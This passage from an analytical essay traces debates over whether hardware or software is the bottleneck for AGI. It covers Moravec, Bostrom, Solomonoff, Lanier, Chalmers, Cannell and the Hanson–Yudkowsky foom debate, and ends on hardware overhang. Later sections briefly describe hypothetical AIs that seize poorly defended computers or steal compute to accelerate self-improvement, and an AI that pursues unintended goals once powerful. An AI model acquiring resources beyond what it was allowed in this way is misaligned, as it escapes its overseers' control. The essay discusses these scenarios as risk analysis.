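The last row comes from programs that took about an hour on 10 MIPS computers. A 10,000 MIPS machine would do the same work in 3.6 seconds. Researchers had therefore written the software before they had a computer that could run it at a useful speed, so hardware was the bottleneck for this task. But they had worked out the method on slow machines, as McCarthy had said in 1976 should be possible. Moravec thought they could not get much further this way, since "research careers are too short" for experiments much more elaborate than these.

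The table cannot show how much of the progress came from speed, because the programs at 100 MIPS were different from those at 1 MIPS, and people had spent years improving them. Moravec did describe one way speed changed the programs. At 1 MIPS, the best ones were finely made by hand. At 100 MIPS, a program could compare its input with a wide range of hypotheses. Such a program had more adjustable numbers than a programmer could set well, so researchers let it learn them from examples.

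Programs for reading printed text followed this course. Around 1990 they relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992, learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of recorded speech from thousands of volunteers.

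This is a better argument for the second premise than the table is, because a program that learns needs less knowledge from its programmers. Moravec also had a biological reason to think that learning could supply much of what a mind needs. The human genome holds only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons one by one, so most of what an adult brain contains must come from experience. If AGI is similar, people have to design only a fairly small part of it. Moravec was defending the softer version of the claim that hardware is sufficient, which says that researchers will find the remaining ideas once they have big machines.

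### Why AI had stalled

Anyone who thought better hardware would lead to general AI had to explain why AI had improved so little since 1960 while computers had improved so much. Moravec answered that AI programs had run at about 1 MIPS for decades while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful. He attributed this mainly to funding. The American military had paid for large machines after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, but this funding dried up at the end of the Vietnam War, and a growing number of research groups shared what was left. He also blamed "a lingering opinion that the early machines really should have been powerful enough", which McCarthy shared. After 1990 the power available to an AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS in 1998.

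Bostrom adopted this explanation and strengthened it. He wrote that AI could not possibly have succeeded in the 1970s and 1980s. The computers of the seventies had about the power of an insect's brain, and they had achieved roughly an insect's intelligence. He attributed the stagnation to machines having stayed near 10^6 ops. Because they had since become faster, he concluded that AI's past failure was no evidence against its future success.

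This goes too far, because weak hardware may be enough to explain the failure without being the only thing that was missing. Bostrom's certainty also depends on treating 10^14 ops, the lower estimate for the brain, as close to the least that AGI could need, and studying brains cannot establish that minimum. By that figure, the AI computers of 1998 were still 200,000 times too slow, so whatever the new machines of the 1990s had made possible, they did it with far less computing power than Bostrom thought necessary.

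### Bostrom's plan for the software

In his 1998 paper, Bostrom did not expect the software for general AI to follow from hardware alone. He had little hope for projects like CYC, an encyclopedia of facts and rules of thumb that a team had been entering by hand for over a decade. He wanted a machine that learned as a child does. Besides fast hardware, it would need sensory input, rules for learning and a suitable initial structure. Cameras and microphones could already supply the input.

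The first learning rule Bostrom considered was backpropagation, the usual way to train an artificial neural network. It compares the network's output with the correct answer and works backwards to adjust the connections. He thought it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time rose dramatically with size. Deep learning later proved him wrong about scaling. He also objected that somebody had to supply the right answer for every output neuron, which is seldom possible outside well-defined tasks.

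He preferred Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. It works without being given the correct answers, and he thought it might scale better. It could not explain everything the brain learns, so he expected to need learning from reward as well, and perhaps some undiscovered rules. He guessed that the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, and that neuroscientists were not far from knowing them.

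The initial structure worried him more. If each mental ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit, people would have to copy an enormous amount of detail. Bostrom thought the evidence pointed the other way:

- Sur and colleagues (1988) had replaced the normal input to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets with nerve fibres carrying signals from the eyes. The auditory cortex became sensitive to visual features.
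- People who had been blind from an early age used their visual cortex to read Braille.
- When young children suffered damage to part of the cortex, other parts could often take over its work.
- The cortex looks much the same from one region to another, and even from one species to another.

He considered the objection that whales and dolphins have much larger cortices than humans but lack abstract language. He replied that the difference might come from changes to a few basic settings in the brain's development, since human intelligence had evolved too quickly for much detailed content to be built into the cortex.

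This evidence suggests that little knowledge is missing. It is much weaker evidence about how soon anyone will find that knowledge, since scientists can take a very long time to discover a short rule. The ferret experiment showed that auditory cortex can learn to process images, but not what rule it uses. Bostrom dated the discovery to 2012, fifteen years after he wrote, and called this "a wild guess". His reasons were that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier and that its instruments were improving quickly.

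In his 2000 paper, Bostrom added brain emulation as a second route to the software. He admitted that it was harder to analyse rigorously when the software would arrive than when the hardware would, and noted that people who were sure AI was centuries away faced the same difficulty.

Bostrom, then, defended only the first of the four claims about hardware, that it is necessary. He expected the ideas to come from neuroscience, where faster computers would help with simulations but be only one tool among many.

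### Vinge and Solomonoff

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the word "singularity" for the upheaval he expected when something more intelligent than humans came into existence. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, a range he based largely on the trend in hardware. He thought it was probably foolish to expect human-level AI before computers were as powerful as the brain. He also expected developing the software to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation", so that human-level AI would arrive only when hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain.

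Those two views fit his dates badly. Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop put hardware parity ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032. At the late end of that range, his window would close before the hardware was ready, let alone the software. Part of the explanation is that his forecast covered not only AI but also computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human mind.

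Vinge thought hardware was necessary for general AI but doubted it was sufficient. In a mailing-list debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he ranked as second most likely a future in which there is no singularity because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity.

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of learning from data, was more definite about what was missing. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he called a general theory of problem solving "the most critical bottleneck". He thought developing one could take 1 to 50 years, most likely 2 to 25. After that he allowed 5 to 10 years for machines that could improve themselves and read English, and a few more for human-level ability in several fields. If "a few" means three, his most likely range for human-level machines is 1995 to 2023.

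Shulman and Sandberg list him among the proponents of the hardware argument, but that date hardly depends on hardware. Solomonoff did believe that a machine must have at least the brain's computing capacity. He guessed that such a machine would cost ten million dollars in 1985, and in an afterthought he raised the figure to between 30 and 100 million. A government could have paid even 100 million dollars. His position was therefore close to the claim that existing hardware is already enough, at least for a rich buyer, and that general AI is delayed by a lack of theory.

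Hardware matters in his essay after human-level AI exists, where it supports the third premise. Let n be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, as a multiple of its human size. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, compared with the starting date, and let s be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

dn/dt = s·x and d(ln x)/dt = A·n

In the first equation, money adds researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set the constant A at (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that the price of computing halves every four years with only the human community at work (n = 1). He expected that in 2025, 100 million dollars would buy 10,000 brain-equivalent machines, which he thought would match the whole community. With spending of ten million dollars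 a year from then on, n becomes infinite after about 11 years. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but he still expected growth of at least a hundredfold.

The result depends heavily on the second equation. If a hundred times as many researchers make progress less than a hundred times as fast, growth is slower and may never become runaway growth.

### The critics

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, attacked the idea that better hardware brings better software. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) wrote that the "Great Shame" of computer science was that people did not write software much better as computers got much faster. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken an hour to index its files for searching, but his new, far faster laptop had to run overnight to index its own.

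He argued that many problems take more than twice as long to solve when they double in size, and that different parts of a computer improve at different rates, so one part holds up the rest. He added that large programs fill up with old code that new code has to accommodate, and that software "breaks before it bends". He saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements."

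The laptop is a poor example because the new one had many more files to index. The point about scaling is more serious. If each added element doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more elements, so a researcher using such a method gains very little from decades of Moore's law. But brains show that thinking can be done with a limited amount of computation. Lanier also conceded that speech recognition and translation had improved, and Moravec had used speech recognition as part of his case for learning.

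Lanier also disagreed with people who expected computers to write the missing software themselves. Somebody would have to write the program that started the process, and he thought humans had given no evidence that they could.

The philosopher David Chalmers accepted most of the argument for an intelligence explosion but rejected the second premise. Chalmers (2010) wrote in *The Singularity* that the history of AI suggested that "the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI is software, not hardware". He thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so hardware trends were a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. He would have been surprised to see it within three decades, but he put the probability of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half. He could be that confident without the second premise because he had other arguments, one of which was that the brain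 is a machine and people will eventually be able to emulate it. He allowed centuries for this.

Chalmers cites Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, as another sceptic of extrapolating from hardware and of forecasts measured in decades. Hofstadter later changed his mind about the pace. In an interview reproduced in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said accelerating progress had caught him and many others completely off guard.

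By then some of the people most worried about AI had also stopped relying on the hardware argument. Anna Salamon (2011) of the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, wrote that most AI researchers suspected that software was the bottleneck. She and Muehlhauser (2012) defended the idea of an intelligence explosion without assuming that Moore's law would continue or that hardware determines progress in software.

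### What a billionfold gain had bought

Shulman and Sandberg tried to settle the second premise by examining how much AI had improved because of better hardware. They found a real but weak link in many fields. Faster computers had helped with chess, text processing and vision, let researchers use larger datasets, and drawn more clever people into computer science. But better software often seemed to produce bigger improvements. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved comparably.

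Shulman and Sandberg suspected that AI progress is limited by steps that researchers have to take one after another. Important inventions are rare, and each experiment has to finish before anyone can plan the next. In Sandberg's example, 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working for ten. If that is right, Solomonoff's second equation is wrong, or at least greatly overestimates progress, and AGI could arrive long after the hardware for it. This possibility led them to the idea of hardware overhang.

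The billionfold figure is weaker evidence than it looks. By Moravec's account, the computing power available to AI programs did not grow between 1970 and 1990. If it then doubled every year until 2010, it grew about a millionfold, a thousandth of the gain for computers in general. The second premise also concerns the decades after brain-level processors become cheap, and in 2010 they were not yet cheap.

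It is also unclear what a comparable gain in intelligence would look like. Chess at least has a scale, the Elo rating, on which a player 100 points above another should win 64% of the time. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, shows that computer chess ratings rose in a nearly straight line over more than 30 years, although computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms both grew exponentially. If progress elsewhere is like this, hardware can matter a great deal even if a billionfold increase never produces a dramatic jump.

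Moravec attributed the rise of chess programs from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997 to a handful of good ideas and "especially" a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore. His claim that hardware is the largest changing input is quite convincing for chess up to 1997. But according to *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the modern program Stockfish can match Deep Blue's rating on a personal computer from 1994. Personal computers were therefore powerful enough for world-class chess three years before Deep Blue won, and only the program was missing. McCarthy could have cited this in his favour, though Moravec could have answered that programmers had much faster computers to test their ideas on by the time they wrote Stockfish.

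Bostrom reviewed his own forecast in a postscript of October 2005, writing that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred, although neuroscience was advancing quickly. In March 2008 he saw more interest in AGI but still no major breakthrough. He explained that in 1998 he had meant to outline a case for expecting superintelligence by 2033, without denying that there was also a case against it. All things considered, he put the probability below 50%. Hardware was progressing on schedule, but he did not say how much of his doubt concerned hardware and how much concerned software.

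## Yudkowsky's argument that understanding was the missing part

Yudkowsky started with a hardware argument cruder than Moravec's. In 1996, at sixteen or seventeen, he wrote the essay *Staring into the Singularity*. Papworth (2005) quotes its opening in a blog post, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Yudkowsky argues there that computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once AIs do the work, they think faster after each doubling, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before: two years, then one year, then six months.

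If the first doubling takes d years, n doublings take

d(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2^(n−1)) = 2d(1 − 1/2^n)

years. With d = 2, the total never passes four years. The tenth doubling, which makes the AIs about a thousand times as fast as at the start, comes a day and a half before the four years are up, and infinitely many more have to fit into the time that remains.

Yudkowsky then took the computer speeds of the day, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power, and found that "the numbers match in: 2021." This seems to be the year when computers would equal the brain, which would put infinite speed in 2025. Whether he meant 2021 as the date for matching the brain or for infinite speed, he allowed no time for writing the software. Shulman and Sandberg's version of the hardware argument allowed two or three decades for it.

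Robin Hanson, an economist, objected that November on a mailing list for people interested in future technology. He wrote that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each improvement. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* that they did not need to get smarter, because computers that design faster computers would speed up enough to complete a task of any difficulty. Hanson answered that computer power does not equal smartness, and he asked for an argument that power would double every two subjective years. Another message in the thread defended the scenario, arguing that it begins only when computers are already about as intelligent as people. This may save the four-year run, but it doesn't support the starting date, because a trend in computing power can be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive only if computing power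 is all it requires.

Eugene Leitl (1996), replying in the same thread, also doubted the doubling. He wrote that computers were hardly getting faster at fetching data from memory, and that a current workstation was equivalent to about 100 neurons. His home computer of two generations earlier had started in about a second, but his new one needed layers of software before he could start working on a problem. Lanier made much the same complaint four years later.

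By 1998 Yudkowsky no longer presented the scenario as a forecast. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) described it as an illustration of positive feedback and conceded that nothing justified assuming an endless 18-month doubling time or AIs with the same abilities as human engineers. He thought instead that, with the computing power of one human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have a machine of more than human scientific ability running within five years. With substantially less computing power, such as a good part of the existing Internet, he thought he would need about ten years.

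On this estimate, a large shortfall in hardware would add only five years of work. Yudkowsky gave no design that anyone could check, so the message is evidence only of what he believed. Within two years, he had moved from using hardware to predict when AGI would arrive to believing that existing hardware was enough, which had been McCarthy's opinion in 1976.

### What hardware could buy

In *Singularity Analysis*, an essay from the same period, Yudkowsky expected the main bottleneck to be an AI's understanding of program architecture, meaning how the parts of a program work together. An AI with this understanding could redesign itself. He ranked computing power second, as something that might still limit an AI that had finished optimising its own code. He called a program built to improve itself a seed AI. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) made seed AI his intended route to superhuman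 intelligence, and in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001) he set out his ideas for building one.

Yudkowsky was not always sure that researchers could find the design on small machines. In a message about IBM's planned Blue Gene computer, he wrote that a decent seed AI should be able to adapt itself to such a machine without needing raw power (Yudkowsky, 1999). But he thought it would be a real problem if people could not develop the seed's architecture without the hardware. The need for hardware during development had been Moravec's main reason for wanting faster computers.

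A reader named Charles Hixson later used these writings to calculate that computing speed would become infinite in March 2004, based on an 18-month doubling time and the series of halving intervals. He also remembered 32 processors at 2 GHz as the minimum for a seed AI, and estimated that about $10,000 would buy twice that by the end of 2001. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: The Dazzle Effect*, replied that the series was a metaphor and could start only once human-equivalent AI researchers existed. He said he had pulled the 32 processors "out of thin air" as an example of what developers might begin with. He added that if human-equivalent hardware were that cheap, AI would probably exist by now, "software problem or no."

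That last remark concedes something to Moravec, since it implies that enough hardware can make up for a lack of ideas. The rest of the message says roughly how much:

| What the builders know | Hardware he thought would be enough |
|---|---|
| What they are doing | To start development, what any profitable business could afford, probably since 1995 |
| Not what they are doing | Probably substantially more than a human brain has |
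| Little more than how to run a simulation of evolution | A computer with the mass of the Moon, which he thought he could "wake up" within a week |

These are three rough points on the curve R(K). The first is a claim about starting the work, so it does not mean that a finished AGI would run on a 1995 office computer.

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002; published as a book chapter in 2007) describes intelligence as a "supersystem" of many specialised parts that depend on one another. Yudkowsky compared these parts to organs. A body without a heart does not work at all, and he thought much the same was true of a mind. He did not think the missing knowledge was a single principle, and he blamed AI's failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple process, such as logic or parallelism, would explain everything.

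Moravec had made almost the same complaint in 1976, but his remedy was to build things on big machines and see what worked. Yudkowsky concluded that researchers needed deeper and more complicated designs. Bostrom had guessed that the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, which would mean researchers were missing only a small amount of knowledge. Yudkowsky disagreed, and his view implied that they were missing a great deal.

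He did allow that general-purpose methods such as neural networks and simulated evolution could be trained on any problem where small changes bring steady improvement, as long as there is enough computing power for the search. He regarded them as useful tools for the early stages of building a mind and no substitute for its design. (He later called everything he had written up to 2002 obsolete, so the details of the design may not represent his later views.)

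### The argument in the 2008 chapter

Yudkowsky (2006) gave the mature version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, drafted for a 2008 book on global catastrophes. He called it "an extremely questionable assumption" that large computers are what makes AI possible. Futurists talk about hardware, he wrote, because they can measure it, while progress in understanding cannot be plotted on a graph. He proposed thinking of a minimum level of understanding needed for AI, which falls as hardware improves, rather than a minimum amount of hardware.

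Put together with *Levels of Organization* and his later writing, the argument runs as follows:

1. Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything. It kept the chance mutations that happened to help, and needed an enormous amount of computation to do it.
2. Evolution cannot plan. It adds a part only if the part is useful immediately, whereas a human designer can add several parts together because they will be useful later.
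3. The brain that resulted is slow in series, noisy and wasteful.
4. Designers who understood intelligence could therefore find a working design with far less search than evolution used, and run it on less compute than a brain.
5. More hardware does not supply this understanding. It mainly lets people succeed with less of it.

Yudkowsky's argument concerns both the computation needed to find or train a mind and the computation needed to run one. Evolution's blindness is relevant to the first, and the brain's slowness and noise to the second. A very wasteful search can still produce an efficient design, so Yudkowsky needed evidence beyond the amount of computation evolution used to show that the brain wastes computation when it thinks.

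### Whether brains waste computation

Yudkowsky gave this argument most fully in 2021, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, and by a neuroscientists' rule of thumb, anything a brain does at the speed of perception takes no more than 100 sequential steps. A chip can do a billion sequential steps every second. A fast serial machine can do the work of a parallel one by running the parallel steps in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible, because each step in a serial computation may need the result of the one before.

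Looking up a name in an alphabetical list of a million shows how much working in sequence can matter. A machine that makes one comparison after another can halve the list each time and finish in about 20 comparisons, while one that has to finish in a single step must make about a million at once. But a brain that can take 100 steps in sequence has more than enough for this search. It would waste operations only on thinking that benefits from much longer chains of steps, and nobody knows how much of intelligence depends on such thinking.

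Yudkowsky made a similar argument about noise. A precise machine can imitate an imprecise one with little computation, but neurons would need many synapses to add two 16-bit numbers exactly.

His third reason was that biology is inefficient, especially at complicated functions that evolved recently. A neuron has to pump thousands of ions back across its membrane after each spike, and Yudkowsky estimated that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires for its computation. (The figures in the 2008 chapter, 15,000 attojoules per synaptic operation and a minimum of 0.003 attojoules per bit, give a ratio of five million.) Neurons are far older than general intelligence, so he expected the brain's software to be even further from perfect, and he was confident that it was less than 1% efficient.

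This is a weak analogy, because the energy an operation uses doesn't affect how many operations a task needs. A brain with perfectly energy-efficient neurons would still do Moravec's 10^14 operations a second. The 1% also matters less than it may seem to, because a hundredfold saving equals only about ten years of hardware growth.

Jacob Cannell, an engineer with a background in neuroscience and graphics processors, replied in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that the brain is close to a practical limit, where improving it much in one respect, such as energy use, would make it worse in another, such as size or speed. He estimated that the brain performs about 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts. Cutting that energy by a factor of a million would leave about one electronvolt for each operation, which he thought too little for an ordinary computer to do the same work reliably.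 An exotic machine that never erases information might manage it, but probably only by being slower, larger or more fragile.

That is a good answer to anyone who expects a practical machine to cut energy use by a factor of a million, but it does not establish how many operations thinking requires.

Cannell's reply about serial speed is better. A modern processor has nearly 100 billion transistors, and if it carries out one instruction at a time, almost all of them do nothing useful. In the same clock cycle it could do tens of thousands of low-precision FLOPs in parallel. A serial method that needs a thousandth as many operations is therefore still slower if each step ties up hardware that could have done ten thousand operations in parallel. He pointed out that the systems that had brought AGI closer ran on GPUs and imitated shallow, highly parallel circuits. He considered transformers, the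 networks behind most language models, shallower than the brain.

Cannell also argued that evolution had searched possible designs for hundreds of millions of years and repeatedly found similar ones in separate lineages. Researchers had then arrived at neural networks too, so he thought a radically more efficient method was unlikely to be waiting. Moravec had used the same similarity between lineages to argue that intelligence must be fairly easy to design. The similarity is not strong evidence for Cannell's conclusion. Every lineage had to build with cells and evolve through small steps that were immediately useful, so we can infer little from it about designs outside those limits.

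Cannell's most useful evidence is a calculation of training compute. At 10^14 synaptic operations a second, a brain performs about 10^23 in its first 32 years, which he equated to 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP on GPUs. He estimated that GPT-4, among the largest models when he wrote, had taken about 10^25 FLOP to train, and he called it "proto-AGI". If that label is fair, engineers were getting near general intelligence with about as much compute as a brain uses in those 32 years. That is how much their methods needed, though, and a better method might need less.

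Some tasks clearly need less compute than a brain uses. Cannell grants this for Go, whose rules are so simple that a small, fast network like AlphaZero's can master it, while most of a human player's brain is of no use in the game. He denies that the same holds for the world at large. Yudkowsky is probably right that some possible AGI would use less compute than a brain, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had found the design that needs the least. But Cannell has the better case on how much less compute an AGI could use, and on whether anybody should expect to discover how to achieve that reduction suddenly.

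### Why more hardware worried him

Moravec welcomed faster computers as the way to AI. Yudkowsky agreed that they made AI easier to build but thought this was bad news. In the 2008 chapter, he wrote that more computing power makes it easier to combine "poorly understood techniques that work", and that there is no obvious reason for it to help make the result safe. He used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI whose makers have chosen its goals well enough that it benefits people. He thought it acceptable to fail at both AI and Friendly AI, or to succeed at both, but disastrous to succeed at AI alone, which Moore's law made easier.

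Yudkowsky in effect compared the least understanding people need to build an AGI with what they need to build one safely. The first falls as computing power grows, while he expected the second to stay the same. Someone who knew enough to build an AGI on slow computers might also know enough to make it safe, but on fast computers somebody can succeed while knowing much less.

To illustrate what can go wrong, Yudkowsky told a story that he warned might be apocryphal. Researchers trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without. It then classified another 100 photographs perfectly. When the Pentagon tried it, it did no better than chance, because the tanks had all been photographed on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The researchers didn't understand what the network had learned, so they couldn't tell from their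 tests that it would fail elsewhere. Yudkowsky feared that the same could happen with an AI's goals. The AI might behave well while it was weak, then pursue something its makers had never intended once it was powerful.

The argument assumes that hardware does nothing for safety, which is doubtful. Cannell's main hope for making AGI safe is to test it in simulations first, as weapons designers test nuclear bombs, and that takes a lot of computing power. But such tests help only if the AI behaves in the simulation as it would outside, and the tank story describes a system that behaved differently outside its tests.

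Yudkowsky did not think governments could solve the problem by controlling supercomputers, since "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop." In his view, only missing knowledge separated people from the danger. He asked readers to imagine that cars and ships all over the world had been running on small pieces of enriched uranium before anyone had thought of a chain reaction. The analogy fits an AGI that a skilled builder could make with ordinary machines. Cannell expected the first AGI to need a supercomputer at least as large as the one that trained GPT-4, and noted that people watch such machines closely. AGI will be much easier to regulate if Cannell is right.

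### Hanson's thousands of small insights

Twelve years after their exchange on the mailing list, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects them. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to secretly improve a set of tools by using them on one another until it can take over most industries. He then described the nearest real case, that of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood what computers could do long before almost anyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and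 his team dispersed.

Hanson doubted that a few missing insights explained this. He thought it would have made little difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen a modern computer. He argued that most tools need "thousands of small insights" before they work well, usually from a large community of people who make and use the tools, and he expected AI to be similar. He also thought a capable AI would have to know an enormous number of things. One of his posts is titled "I Heart Cyc", after a project Bostrom had dismissed, which aimed to enter common knowledge by hand.

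Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did not feed back strongly enough into the thing that was improving them. He proposed "recursivity" as a factor, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs. Engelbart's team had a better way to edit documents but still had the same brains, whereas an AI that improves its own design changes the system doing the designing. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another post from the debate, he imagined that Intel's engineers had to work with ten-year-old computers. He thought it would be very wrong to expect their progress to fall to the level of ten years before, which suggests that the engineers' brains contributed more than their machines. He admitted that this was a guess. The example also shows that the historical trend already includes some feedback, because engineers have always used existing chips to help design new ones.

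Hanson called the point they disagreed on "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. He listed it among the reasons one competitor might pull far ahead of the rest. If the design of a mind is lumpy, K can jump, R can fall by a large factor within months, and the first team to make the right choices may have far more computing power than it needs. Otherwise, R falls gradually and other teams have time to copy each improvement.

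Yudkowsky attacked the search for a single key to intelligence, but he still expected a few insights to bring a sudden gain. These views are compatible if a mind, like a body, needs many parts working together. A design with nine of its ten necessary parts may do almost nothing, so the insight that supplies the tenth can bring a large gain, even though the other nine were just as necessary. Hanson thought each part brings some benefit when it arrives. The number of insights therefore matters less than whether each is much use without the others.

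Hanson also took brain emulation seriously. It needs fast computers and good scans but little of the understanding that Yudkowsky thought was missing. Hardware forecasts are more useful for emulation because researchers know the method in outline and can roughly calculate how much computing power it needs, although Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates varied enormously with the level of detail simulated. Hanson had already published a mathematical model in 1998 of an economy in which computer owners can turn their machines into skilled workers by running emulations. The world economy in his model doubles within months, which is extremely fast by historical standards, but the growth is spread across the economy and no single machine takes over.

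### Chimpanzees and humans

Both men had to explain how humans became so much more powerful than chimpanzees. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that the human brain is three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and the prefrontal cortex six times as large. Natural selection had acted on human ancestors at a fairly steady rate for millions of years, and no part of the brain had grown a hundredfold. Yet humans went "from caves to skyscrapers" within a few tens of thousands of years. He concluded that software is more important than hardware, and that a small increase in hardware can support a large improvement in software.

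The first lesson does not follow from the comparison alone, because size and wiring changed together and no one can say how much each contributed. The numbers could even support Moravec. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it triples in less than two and a half years and grows sixfold in less than four. If size made most of the difference, a machine with the mind of a chimpanzee would need only a few years of ordinary hardware progress to reach the human level. The comparison does support Yudkowsky's warning about sudden jumps, since on either explanation a modest change in the brain had enormous effects.

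Hanson put the rise of humans in a series with farming and industry, each of which brought much faster growth. Humans displaced chimpanzees, farmers displaced hunters, and industry displaced farming, but the later winners did not pull as far ahead of everyone else as the earlier ones. He attributed this mainly to leaks of information, because people could copy farming and industry from those who had them, while chimpanzees could not copy humans. Companies and laboratories can copy one another, so on this view a new AI is more likely to resemble a new industry than a new species.

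Culture is a further reason to doubt that the jump came from better brains alone. Yudkowsky wrote that human brains are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago, so almost all the progress from the first farms to skyscrapers came from knowledge that people accumulated and passed on. This favours Hanson's emphasis on content. Yudkowsky can reply that chimpanzees do not build skyscrapers however long they are given, and that some change in the brain must have made human culture possible. Both can be true, since a small change in the brain's design may have started the process and accumulated content may then have accounted for most of the progress.

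For AI, much depends on whether a new system has to accumulate that content slowly or can absorb what people have already written down. *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the human case probably could not happen twice, even if AI started from a position as "staggeringly lopsided" as the one humans started from.

### Returns on investment

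Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to turn the dispute into a question that evidence could help answer. An AI working to improve itself or its successors can obtain more computing power, make its computers faster or improve its algorithms. In the inequality, the first two raise C and the third lowers R. He asked how much further improvement each would produce. Hanson had raised nearly the same question in 1996, when he wrote that everything depended on how quickly getting smarter becomes harder.

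Yudkowsky illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that result from each one. If we apply the idea to AI, so that one improvement leads on average to k more, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

which comes to 1/(1 − k) if k is below one. At k = 0.9994, the series ends up at about 1,700 improvements. At k = 1.0006, the figure for Fermi's reactor, it grows without limit. A tiny change in the return on each improvement can therefore separate a process that dies out from one that does not. (Yudkowsky denied that he was arguing by analogy. He wanted a simple example of feedback before a complicated one.)

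He described three possibilities:

- *A fizzle, with k below one.* Each further gain in ability takes exponentially more computing power. An AI that invests an amount of work w gets a return of only log(w). With w at a million, the natural logarithm is about 13.8, and adding that to the million and trying again yields almost nothing more.
- *Combustion, with k slightly above one.* AIs join an economy that already grows exponentially, and growth speeds up gradually as they take over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
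- *An explosion, with k well above one and fast feedback.* An AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals the use of far more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky thought the explosion more likely, and his main evidence was again human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* had not taken ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he inferred that better minds had not required exponentially more selection. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is also better evidence about returns to evolution than about returns to an AI's own research, which may run out of easy improvements sooner.

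Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its curves for returns on investment and state which historical facts would prove those curves wrong. Chip progress, chess programs and the fossil record could then be used as evidence against either side. He did not expect the exercise to produce a date. Seventeen years after he calculated a date of 2021, he gave the timing of an intelligence explosion as an example of something people would like to know but probably can't.

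## Hardware overhang

If AGI is waiting for an idea, computers will keep getting faster in the meantime. Hardware overhang is the surplus of existing hardware over what the first AGI needs to run, at the moment its software is ready. If the software is ready at time T, the size of the overhang is

H = C(T) / R_run(K(T))

where R_run is the running compute that one copy needs. When H is 1, the builders can run a single AGI and have nothing to spare. When H is 1,000, they can run a thousand copies on the first day, or perhaps one copy that is much faster or larger. As with Moravec's forecasts, someone has to say whose hardware C stands for. It could be the builders' own machine, or all the computers they could rent or buy within a few months.

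### Where the term came from

Yudkowsky was using the term by late 2008. In *Hard takeoff*, a post from his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AGI that runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the Internet or legally rents more machines. He guessed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make it only ten times as fast at improving itself. But every later improvement would also run on all the new hardware, so a process that had almost stopped might become self-sustaining.

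He suspected there was also "a subtler sort of hardware overhang" in the speed of individual processors. Nobody knew how to use that speed for thinking, and whoever found out might suddenly make high-quality thought run at the speed of chips instead of neurons.

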